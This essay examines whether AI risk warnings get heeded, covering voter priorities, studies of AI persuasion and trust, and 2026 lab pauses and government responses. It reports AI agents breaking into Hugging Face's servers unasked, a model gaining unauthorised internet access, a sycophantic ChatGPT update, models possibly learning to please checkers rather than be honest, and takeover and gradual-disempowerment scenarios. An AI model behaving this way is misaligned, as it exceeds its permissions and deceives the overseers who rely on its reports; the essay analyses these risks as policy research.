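A government can work on many problems at once, so officials can deal with an issue that isn't a top priority. Low priority matters most when a policy has visible costs for many people, because politicians then expect to lose votes from those who pay and gain few from those who approve, as with Washington's carbon taxes.

Officials can often act without public demand if the costs are small or hard to see. Few voters asked for Basel III or the Montreal Protocol. In 2021, three years after voters rejected a carbon price for the second time, Washington State's legislature put a declining cap on the state's emissions and made companies buy permits. Opponents put repeal on the ballot in 2024, but 62% of voters chose to keep the law.

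Governments can act on a risk that voters give low priority, but their policies are easier to reverse if few people will vote to defend them. In August 2022, while 37% of Americans were naming economic problems as the most important, Congress passed about $370 billion of climate and energy measures. The measures relied on subsidies, which are more popular than taxes. In 2025 a new Congress cut many of these subsidies, and climate change stayed near the bottom of voters' priorities.

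Low public attention also helps organised industries. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper found that managers usually got the corporate takeover rules they wanted when voters were not paying attention, and got them less often when voters were. When voters rank a risk low, officials may be free to act on it, but the companies they regulate will have more say over what they do.

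Most voters would notice little cost from safety standards for AI companies, so the standards could pass even if voters gave them low priority. Politicians may also respond to concern before it decides elections. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found in the spring that only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues, but after the midterms the law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda. A rule that slowed AI substantially would be harder to pass if many people's incomes depended on AI, because supporters would be asking voters to accept a visible cost, as with a carbon tax. The 86% who now favour standards might then be much less committed.

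## How much weight people give to warnings from AI systems

Most of the warnings about AI that voters have heard so far came from people, but AI systems could give such warnings too. How much these would add depends on whether people believe them, change their opinions because of them, and then act. Each step can happen without the next. Someone can accept an AI's figures on flood risk without becoming more worried, or become more worried without buying insurance.

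### Early experiments with simple algorithms

Psychologists long assumed that people distrust advice from machines. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants predicted either how well business students had done, based on their applications, or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. They also chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's predictions or on a person's, usually their own. In every experiment, people's errors were larger than the model's, by 15 to 29% for the students and 90 to 97% for the states.

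Participants who had first watched the model make 10 or 15 predictions were less likely to bet on it, generally even if they had seen it beat the human. Watching a person make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce their willingness to bet on the person. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

The name suggests a general dislike of machines, but Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite when people had not seen the machine make mistakes. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the same advice (163 pounds) and guessed again. Some read that the number came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of other people. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

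Weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from people, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 after hearing from the algorithm and to 149 after hearing from people. Participants also preferred the algorithm's advice when predicting song rankings and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result for attraction, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

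Logg and colleagues found that experts behaved differently. They gave forecasting questions to 70 American national security professionals, who largely ignored advice whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants. The sample was small and the advice was a number without any supporting argument, but such officials are among the people a warning about AI would most need to reach.

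The two sets of results are compatible, because people seem willing to trust an algorithm until they see it make a mistake. The outcome of an AI's forecast about human control might be decades away, so nobody would have seen the forecast turn out wrong, and that should make people more willing to accept it. But most people who use chatbots have seen one state something false, and they may trust its forecasts less as a result.

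### How well current AI systems change minds

The algorithms in those experiments only supplied numbers, whereas current AI systems can argue. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each person found convincing. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's checked claims as true and none as false.

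In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. They reported that when GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponents, such as their age and politics, the odds that they moved towards its position were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human. In *Author Correction* (2026), the researchers withdrew the claim that personal information had made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, after finding a calculation error.

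A much larger study also suggests that personal information matters little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a percentage point to the change in opinion. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was simply told to be persuasive. But the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

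In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that current AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had prepared for about eight hours. After practising against the AI that beat them, they still lost by about 4 points.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

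Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants could hardly tell when they were being misled, as the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. An AI that wrongly argued that humans were safely in control might therefore be as convincing as one that correctly said they were not.

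The effect also faded, from an average change in opinion of 12.9 points to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That was still larger than the effect of the human persuaders, which the researchers could no longer detect. A warning about a slow harm has to hold people's attention for years, so an AI would probably have to repeat it many times.

### From opinion to action

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few persuasion studies that measure what people do afterwards. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed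 by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, raising them by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined facts with emotional appeals, requests for small commitments and other techniques raised them by 23.7 points. A plain factual warning from an AI would therefore have nearly a third less effect on behaviour than one using the combined strategy, though the effect would still be large.

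The effect on signatures was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This could matter a lot for AI risk, because most Americans say they are concerned about it but give it low priority. An AI might achieve more by suggesting a specific action to people who are already worried than by trying to convince people who aren't.

The actions in these experiments required little time or money, however. Signing a petition takes a minute, and participants in a charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues could give away any part of a £1 bonus. AI persuaders raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect when participants had another chance to donate about four and a half months later. No experiment has tested whether an AI can persuade people to accept a lasting sacrifice, such as a higher tax or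 the loss of a useful product.

### Whether it matters that an AI is speaking

To test whether people discount a message because an AI wrote it, researchers keep the message or the chatbot the same and change only what they tell participants about the source.

| Study | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues, 2019 | A person's weight | Algorithm label more effective |
| Gallegos and colleagues, 2025 | Policy proposals | No significant difference |
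| Boissin and colleagues, 2025 | Conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs | No significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues, 2026 | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Human label more effective |

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies, including research on engineering the climate. The message moved opinions by nearly 10 points on average. Its effect did not differ significantly between participants told that an AI had written it and those told that a human policy expert had, although nearly all of them believed the label. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was.

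Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found the same in conversations. A chatbot reduced unfounded beliefs about as much when presented as an expert as when presented as an AI. About a fifth of the "expert" group suspected they were talking to an AI, but excluding them did not change the result.

The newest of these studies is less favourable to AI. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected people to be more open to correction from a machine, but belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points when participants thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a person. Participants also considered the AI less neutral. The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI, because the researchers removed 87 people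 who doubted that their partner was human, and those people may have been harder to persuade. But the gap is large, and Ballot and colleagues plausibly suggest that people may be warier of machines on subjects that affect them personally, and that attitudes to AI may have become more negative since the earlier studies.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), an older survey of the field, describes an experiment with a similar result. People disliked vaccine messages more when the label named an AI as the source instead of a health authority such as the CDC. This experiment is probably the closest anyone has come to comparing an AI with a human authority giving the same warning about a risk. Researchers do not seem to have made that comparison for a harm decades away.

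Political attacks could reduce an AI's influence further. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Some of them first read that the model was biased against their party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. This made them argue more and reduced the model's persuasive effect by 28%. Most of the effect remained after this single short message, but a real campaign against an AI's warning could go on for years, as the one against climate science did.

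### How AI hurricane forecasts earned trust

Experts in hurricane forecasting give machine warnings a great deal of weight. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks one from Google DeepMind among its best tools, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In the first part of the 2026 season, it predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days ahead, according to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026).

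The model earned this reputation quickly because its forecasts could be checked so often. The center issues a new forecast for each active storm every six hours, so a ten-day storm produces about 40 forecasts, and anyone can compare each one with the storm's path within days. Forecasters often see the model make mistakes, but they judge it by its average error over a season. By contrast, the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments saw at most 15 predictions.

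Forecasters also compare the model's forecast with those of other models and use their own judgement before issuing a warning. Being free to depart from the model probably makes them more comfortable with it, since *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. The public then hears the warning from an agency it has relied on for decades. Most people in a hurricane's path are trusting the center and may not know that an AI was involved.

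A warning that humans will lose control of AI over the next twenty years would have none of these advantages. People could score it only once, possibly when it was too late to act. They might not agree on the score, because there is no standard measure of human control like a storm's position or wind speed. The government institutes and independent groups that evaluate AI systems are also only a few years old, so none has the hurricane center's reputation.

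An AI could build a partial track record by making shorter-term forecasts, such as what share of a company's software changes people will still review a year from now. If dozens of these proved accurate, its long-term warnings would deserve more attention. But they would still be unproven, just as a good record on five-day hurricane forecasts is little evidence of skill at predicting the climate in 2050.

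### How much weight such a warning deserves

People might reasonably give a warning from an AI more weight than the same warning from a scientist. Few people can question a leading scientist for an hour, but hundreds of millions talk to chatbots every week. An AI can answer each person's objections without getting tired or irritated. It may also have more information than any one expert about the many parts of the economy and government where people might be losing influence.

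These advantages help only if people can trust what the AI says, and developers have a lot of control over that. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build persuasive models could decide which positions the models argue for. A company could train its models to play down or emphasise the risk of losing control, and users might never find out.

Training can also unintentionally distort a model's answers. Models learn partly from people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the model too flattering. A flattering model may tell a worried user that a danger is serious and a relaxed user that it is exaggerated. A warning is therefore more informative when the user was clearly hoping for reassurance.

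Even a developer that wants an honest model cannot be sure it has one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall, but have no measurements of sunshine. During training the AI might learn to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer the checkers would judge correct. These two kinds of AI behave differently only on questions the checkers would get wrong, so rewarding good answers cannot favour the honest one as long as the checkers make no mistakes.

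Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof doesn't show that honest AI is impossible or even unlikely, and methods that examine a model's internal workings might do better. But human checkers could easily misjudge whether humans are gradually losing control, so an honest model and a merely agreeable one might give different answers to that question.

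Agreement among rival companies' models can make a warning more credible because no one company controls them all, but how much more depends on whether the models reached their answers independently. Suppose people initially put the chance of a real danger at 10%, and each of five models has an 80% chance of warning if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not. One warning then raises the probability to about 31%. If the models are independent, five warnings raise it to about 99%.

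But the models learn from much of the same text, including decades of essays and science fiction about machines taking over. If they are all repeating that text, five warnings are no stronger evidence than one. Even if there is only a 50% chance that they are all repeating the same source, five warnings raise the probability to only 38%. Agreement would be much stronger evidence if the models relied on different information, for example if each had examined the records of a different company.

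### An AI's testimony about AI

Courts sometimes give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who made it, on the theory that people rarely say such things unless they are true. An AI's warning about AI can look like such a statement, because an AI that wanted more influence would have little reason to tell people to take some of that influence back.

This argument assumes that the AI has interests of its own and chose to speak against them, which is hard to establish. The developer's interests are easier to identify. A warning from its own product could expose the company to lawsuits and stricter regulation, but it could also be good marketing, because a system that might escape human control sounds very capable. Strict rules may also hurt smaller competitors more than large companies that can afford to comply.

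The remedy an AI recommends helps show whether its warning is marketing for its developer. A general statement that AI could become dangerous does the developer almost no harm. The company has much less to gain from a warning that it should stop training a more powerful successor, so marketing is a poor explanation for that warning.

How much weight a warning deserves also depends on what the developer trained the model to say. If a company has taught its models to talk about the dangers of AI, they will probably do so whether or not the danger is growing, so their warnings are weak evidence. A warning from a model trained to be reassuring would be much stronger evidence. For the same reason, the lack of a warning from that model would be only weak evidence that the danger is not growing.

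Outsiders can avoid much of this uncertainty if the AI gives them something to check. Suppose a model reports that a bank's staff now approve 99% of its lending recommendations in under ten seconds. An auditor can check this against the bank's records without judging whether the model is honest or what its developer wants. A forecast that humans will have lost control of the financial system by 2045 cannot be checked this way, so people have to rely much more on their opinion of the AI and its developer.

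## Human warnings about losing control of AI

The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, as Veiga recounts in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Since 2023, many of the people giving such warnings have been building AI themselves. The harm they describe has not happened, so nobody can yet say whether the warning is accurate, only how far societies have accepted it and acted on it.

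### Public statements, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab paused, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

Two months later, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to Veiga. They included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Neither had signed the earlier letter, which asked them to take specific action.

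Governments endorsed part of the warning that November, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed at Bletchley Park in England that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and might be difficult to control. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the call, but the heads of the leading labs did not.

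### What the warners asked for in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026, described how much of its AI development the company had handed to AI. Claude models had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May. Anthropic thought AI systems might eventually design and build their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Rare faults in today's models could then become more common and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control.

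Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It expected to slow down or pause only if other leading developers verifiably did so too, and it admitted that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. A joint pause would require labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and agree on what would start it, what would end it and who would decide.

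Headlines made Anthropic's position sound more drastic than it was. Fortune's headline for *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) also said that the company "urges a global pause", and ABC7's headline for *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (2026) used the phrase "global freeze". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had told CNN that the industry needed a "brake pedal". He wanted someone to create a way to slow or stop AI development, but was not yet asking anyone to use it.

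The September warnings were blunter. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Within days, Veiga's article for the Associated Press had credited Hubinger's estimate to Coxon.

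On September 12, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that in July OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, during testing, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

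His plan had three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian countries. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but he believed an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

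Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours. *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (Reuters, 2026) described this as a call for a pause, which Amodei had explicitly not made. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it would expect to slow or pause if its rivals did.

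### What the companies did

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. On August 18, the month after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). In a broader pause from September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

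The September pause shows that a leading lab can stop for eleven days without collapsing. But the lab paused because something had already gone wrong, and the pause ended long before anyone could have solved the larger problem. OpenAI may have been slower to respond to warnings from its own staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

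Anthropic carried out the first step of Amodei's plan in October, when it gave six staff members at the evaluation group METR access similar to an employee's. In November it agreed to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and to delay one pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

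In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a real pause followed by a deal with China.

| Measure | Estimated delay in fully automating AI research |
|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued | About 2 weeks |

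Lifland estimated that the six-week pause in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. These figures come from the group's own model and are very uncertain. But even if the estimate for the 14-day wait were five times too low, Anthropic would gain less than three months, whereas Amodei had hoped for a year or two. Amodei's proposed law also includes a principle on pacing, which might add more time.

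### What governments did

President Trump at first dismissed the September warnings. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*), and on September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*). Two weeks later he hosted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's current name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", Basu reports. The accord creates no legal duties (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

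Trump came to accept some of the danger from AI that he had earlier denied, but he still opposed robust regulation. On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*).

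China's leader, Xi Jinping, warned in July that AI must not evade human control, Veiga notes. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). On November 9 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but neither the United States nor China did (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a global framework within a year, Al Jazeera reported.

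| Response | What it involves | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Some training stopped for up to two weeks | No, and both are over |
| White House Accord | Self-policing with outside evaluators | No |
| US–China dialogue | Talks and an incident channel | No |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and incident alerts | No |
| Guterres's appeal | A request for a framework by November 2027 | No |
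| California's SB 53 (2025) | Published safety plans and incident reports | Yes, for large developers |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Yes, for the most capable models sold in the EU |

Neither of the binding laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. But the American government can act quickly. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security and did not claim that the models might escape control.

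### The case for doubting the warning

Sceptics point out that a company can profit from describing its product as dangerously powerful. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before its June report.

This is a good reason to discount what the companies say, but it doesn't explain all the warnings. Coxon left the industry. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely, and Bengio is a university professor. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan also reflects badly on a company that markets itself on safety.

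Another objection is that people have been wrong about AI for decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could within twenty years. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But recent progress has been easy to measure. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 its best models could complete software tasks that took people about four minutes, and that two years later they could complete tasks that took people 12 hours. The break-ins of 2026 were also real, although people had disabled some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests.

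The evidence for the probabilities is much weaker. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, written with advice from more than 100 experts, found early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that would allow a loss of control. Veiga reports that it called the likelihood and timing "unusually ambiguous".

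The exact probability of extinction matters because people could also die as a result of delaying AI. Suppose waiting a year would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is 10%, the delay would save an average of 80 million of the world's 8 billion people. But if AI would otherwise soon prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, 6 million people would die because of the delay. At a 10% risk, the case for waiting is still overwhelming. At 1%, the delay would save only 8 million people, so the decision is close unless one also counts the generations who would never be born. Nobody knows whether a year would reduce the risk by a tenth, so it matters a great deal what developers would do with the time.

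Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fraud. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in a 2025 study of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Government agencies may be less able to attend to both. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias. Incident reports and outside audits would help with both kinds of harm, but slowing AI development would do little for people already treated unfairly by existing systems.

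### When the warners are also the builders

AI executives repeat the warning and keep building, unlike Exxon's, who publicly dismissed their own scientists' findings. According to Basu, Anthropic told investors in its draft share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a value above $2 trillion. Companies list every conceivable risk in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe.

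The people building AI know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, so their warnings are worth hearing. But listeners may reasonably wonder why people who saw a 10% chance of extinction would carry on. According to Coxon, researchers see the danger but continue because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. This is a collective action problem, so their behaviour is consistent with sincere fear, but it is equally consistent with exaggeration. A company could settle whether its warnings are sincere by giving up something valuable, but the delays Anthropic has accepted so far are small.

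In principle, the companies building AI are unusually able to act on their own warning. Climate scientists could not close power stations, but a few AI companies could slow the whole field, much as a few chemical companies could stop making CFCs. But CFCs were a sideline for DuPont, while AI is almost the entire business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and both need investors' money to keep up. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one lab alone would mostly change who was in front.

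An agreement between rivals to slow down could also break competition law, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. The companies that want a slowdown are therefore waiting for the government to organise it, but Trump expects the companies to police themselves.

### How far the warning had got by December 2026

| Step | Reached? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
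| Heard | Yes | Trump, Xi and Guterres have all responded in public |
| Officially endorsed | Partly | The Bletchley declaration, but Trump's "hoax" remark |
| Publicly believed | Mostly | Most Americans say they are concerned |
| Given priority | Rarely | About 1% of Americans name AI as the top problem |
| Decided on | Very little | Binding rules on reporting and risk assessment, none on speed |
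| Carried out and sustained | Barely | Evaluators inside some labs, and short pauses that have ended |

Acceptance is the hardest step to judge because the warning contains two claims. Many governments accept that AI could escape human control, but far fewer accept that companies should therefore slow down. The United States, where most of the leading labs are, opposes rules that would require a slowdown. Even the people giving the warning disagree about how much slowing is necessary.

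They may not have long to settle it. Amodei's 6 to 12 months run from March to September 2027, and Guterres's framework would not be due until that November. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree.

Amodei predicted what AI agents might become capable of, and he could be right even if no swarm has taken over the internet by the autumn of 2027, because better safeguards could prevent it. Many people will probably still call the warning a false alarm. Evaluators could settle much of the question by testing, in a sealed copy of a network, whether the newest models could have taken it over.

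## Whether honest AI warnings about declining human control would be acted on

People could lose control to AI so slowly that no single event revealed it, even if every AI did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes this as a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Honest AI systems might foresee this loss and warn people, but those people would be losing the means to act on the warning.

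### How people could lose control without an AI revolt

Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. This dependence gives people some power even where they have few formal rights, because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

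AI could remove much of that power. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxing people's wages and spending, and $20 from companies run almost entirely by AI. A strike that halved people's wages and spending would cost the government $40. If the shares were reversed, the same strike would cost it $10. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a government funded mainly by AI profits would have little reason to keep its citizens represented, as in some oil-rich states. Norway gets part of its revenue from oil and has stayed democratic, but it was a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969.

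Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice their loss of control and coordinate to stop it, because losing control in one area causes losses in others. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but the companies replacing them with AI would have more money each year to influence politicians and public opinion, and could win rules that made them richer still. AI would also give states new ways to shape what citizens believe, which would make organised opposition harder.

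The early stages of disempowerment might be pleasant. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper who had led a team at Anthropic, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that he expected goods and services to become much cheaper at first. He also thought politicians who relied on AI advisers would represent voters better for a while. An AI that warned of disempowerment then would be warning people whose lives were improving.

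*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the economic part of the argument unconvincing as stated. Wiblin objected that people who own AI companies could stop working and still grow richer. Duvenaud answered that English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. The example shows that owners can see their influence declining and still lose it. But many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, and Duvenaud admitted that he had no decisive argument that people would fail to keep even a small share.

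### The optimistic argument

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made the best-known case for optimism when people debated the paper on the online forum LessWrong in 2025. It rests on five premises:

1. Honest AIs would foresee the loss of control.
2. People would ask them about it.
3. People would believe the answer.
4. Those with power would want to keep it.
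5. They could still act in time.

Greenblatt assumed that developers had learned to make an AI faithfully serve a particular person. People would then ask their AIs where different ways of running a company or government would lead, and would reject any that left humans with no control. He did not think this required an international agreement, because shareholders, directors and politicians would each protect their own power. Duvenaud acknowledged that the paper had not directly addressed this obvious objection.

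### Whether AIs would foresee the loss and people would ask

An AI that could do the work of economists and political scientists should be able to recognise a danger that Kulveit and colleagues have already described. Predicting when that danger would become irreversible is much harder. Companies train AI mainly on tasks they can sell and whose results they can check, and slow political change provides few checked results to learn from. AI could therefore replace most workers before it became good at forecasting the consequences.

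Many people would probably ask an AI about the danger, since so many already use chatbots, but the people with the power to act may ask different questions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI serving unwise people's preferences will not make them wise. Byrnes thought the world's best economists would all have advised Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's former president, against price controls. Chávez could have consulted them, but he either did not ask or did not listen.

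Byrnes's other example was the American rules that held back COVID-19 testing in early 2020. Junior staff would have asked an AI for the standard procedure, and their superiors would have asked which decision was least likely to embarrass them. No official would have asked whether to make testing illegal, so the AI could have answered every question honestly without changing the outcome.

Byrnes was unsure how far to take this argument. An AI could warn people about the danger before anyone asked, or give more weight to what a user would want after careful thought than to what the user wants now. That might produce better decisions, but developers would then be training AIs to steer people towards the developers' idea of wisdom. Users who discovered this might reasonably stop listening to the AIs.

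### Whether people would believe the answer

Duvenaud expects people to notice that AI systems are biased but still find them the most trustworthy source available, much as they do with Wikipedia. Experiments suggest that AIs can change people's opinions, at least for a while. But millions of people who privately believe a warning may each do nothing, and avoiding disempowerment would require many of them to act together.

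Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, suggests that for AI advisers to help, people would have to trust them, the advisers would have to deserve that trust by using reliable methods, and different advisers would have to share enough of those methods for people to trust one another's advisers. Goldhaber was writing about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds more capable AI, but the reasoning also applies to a slower loss of control.

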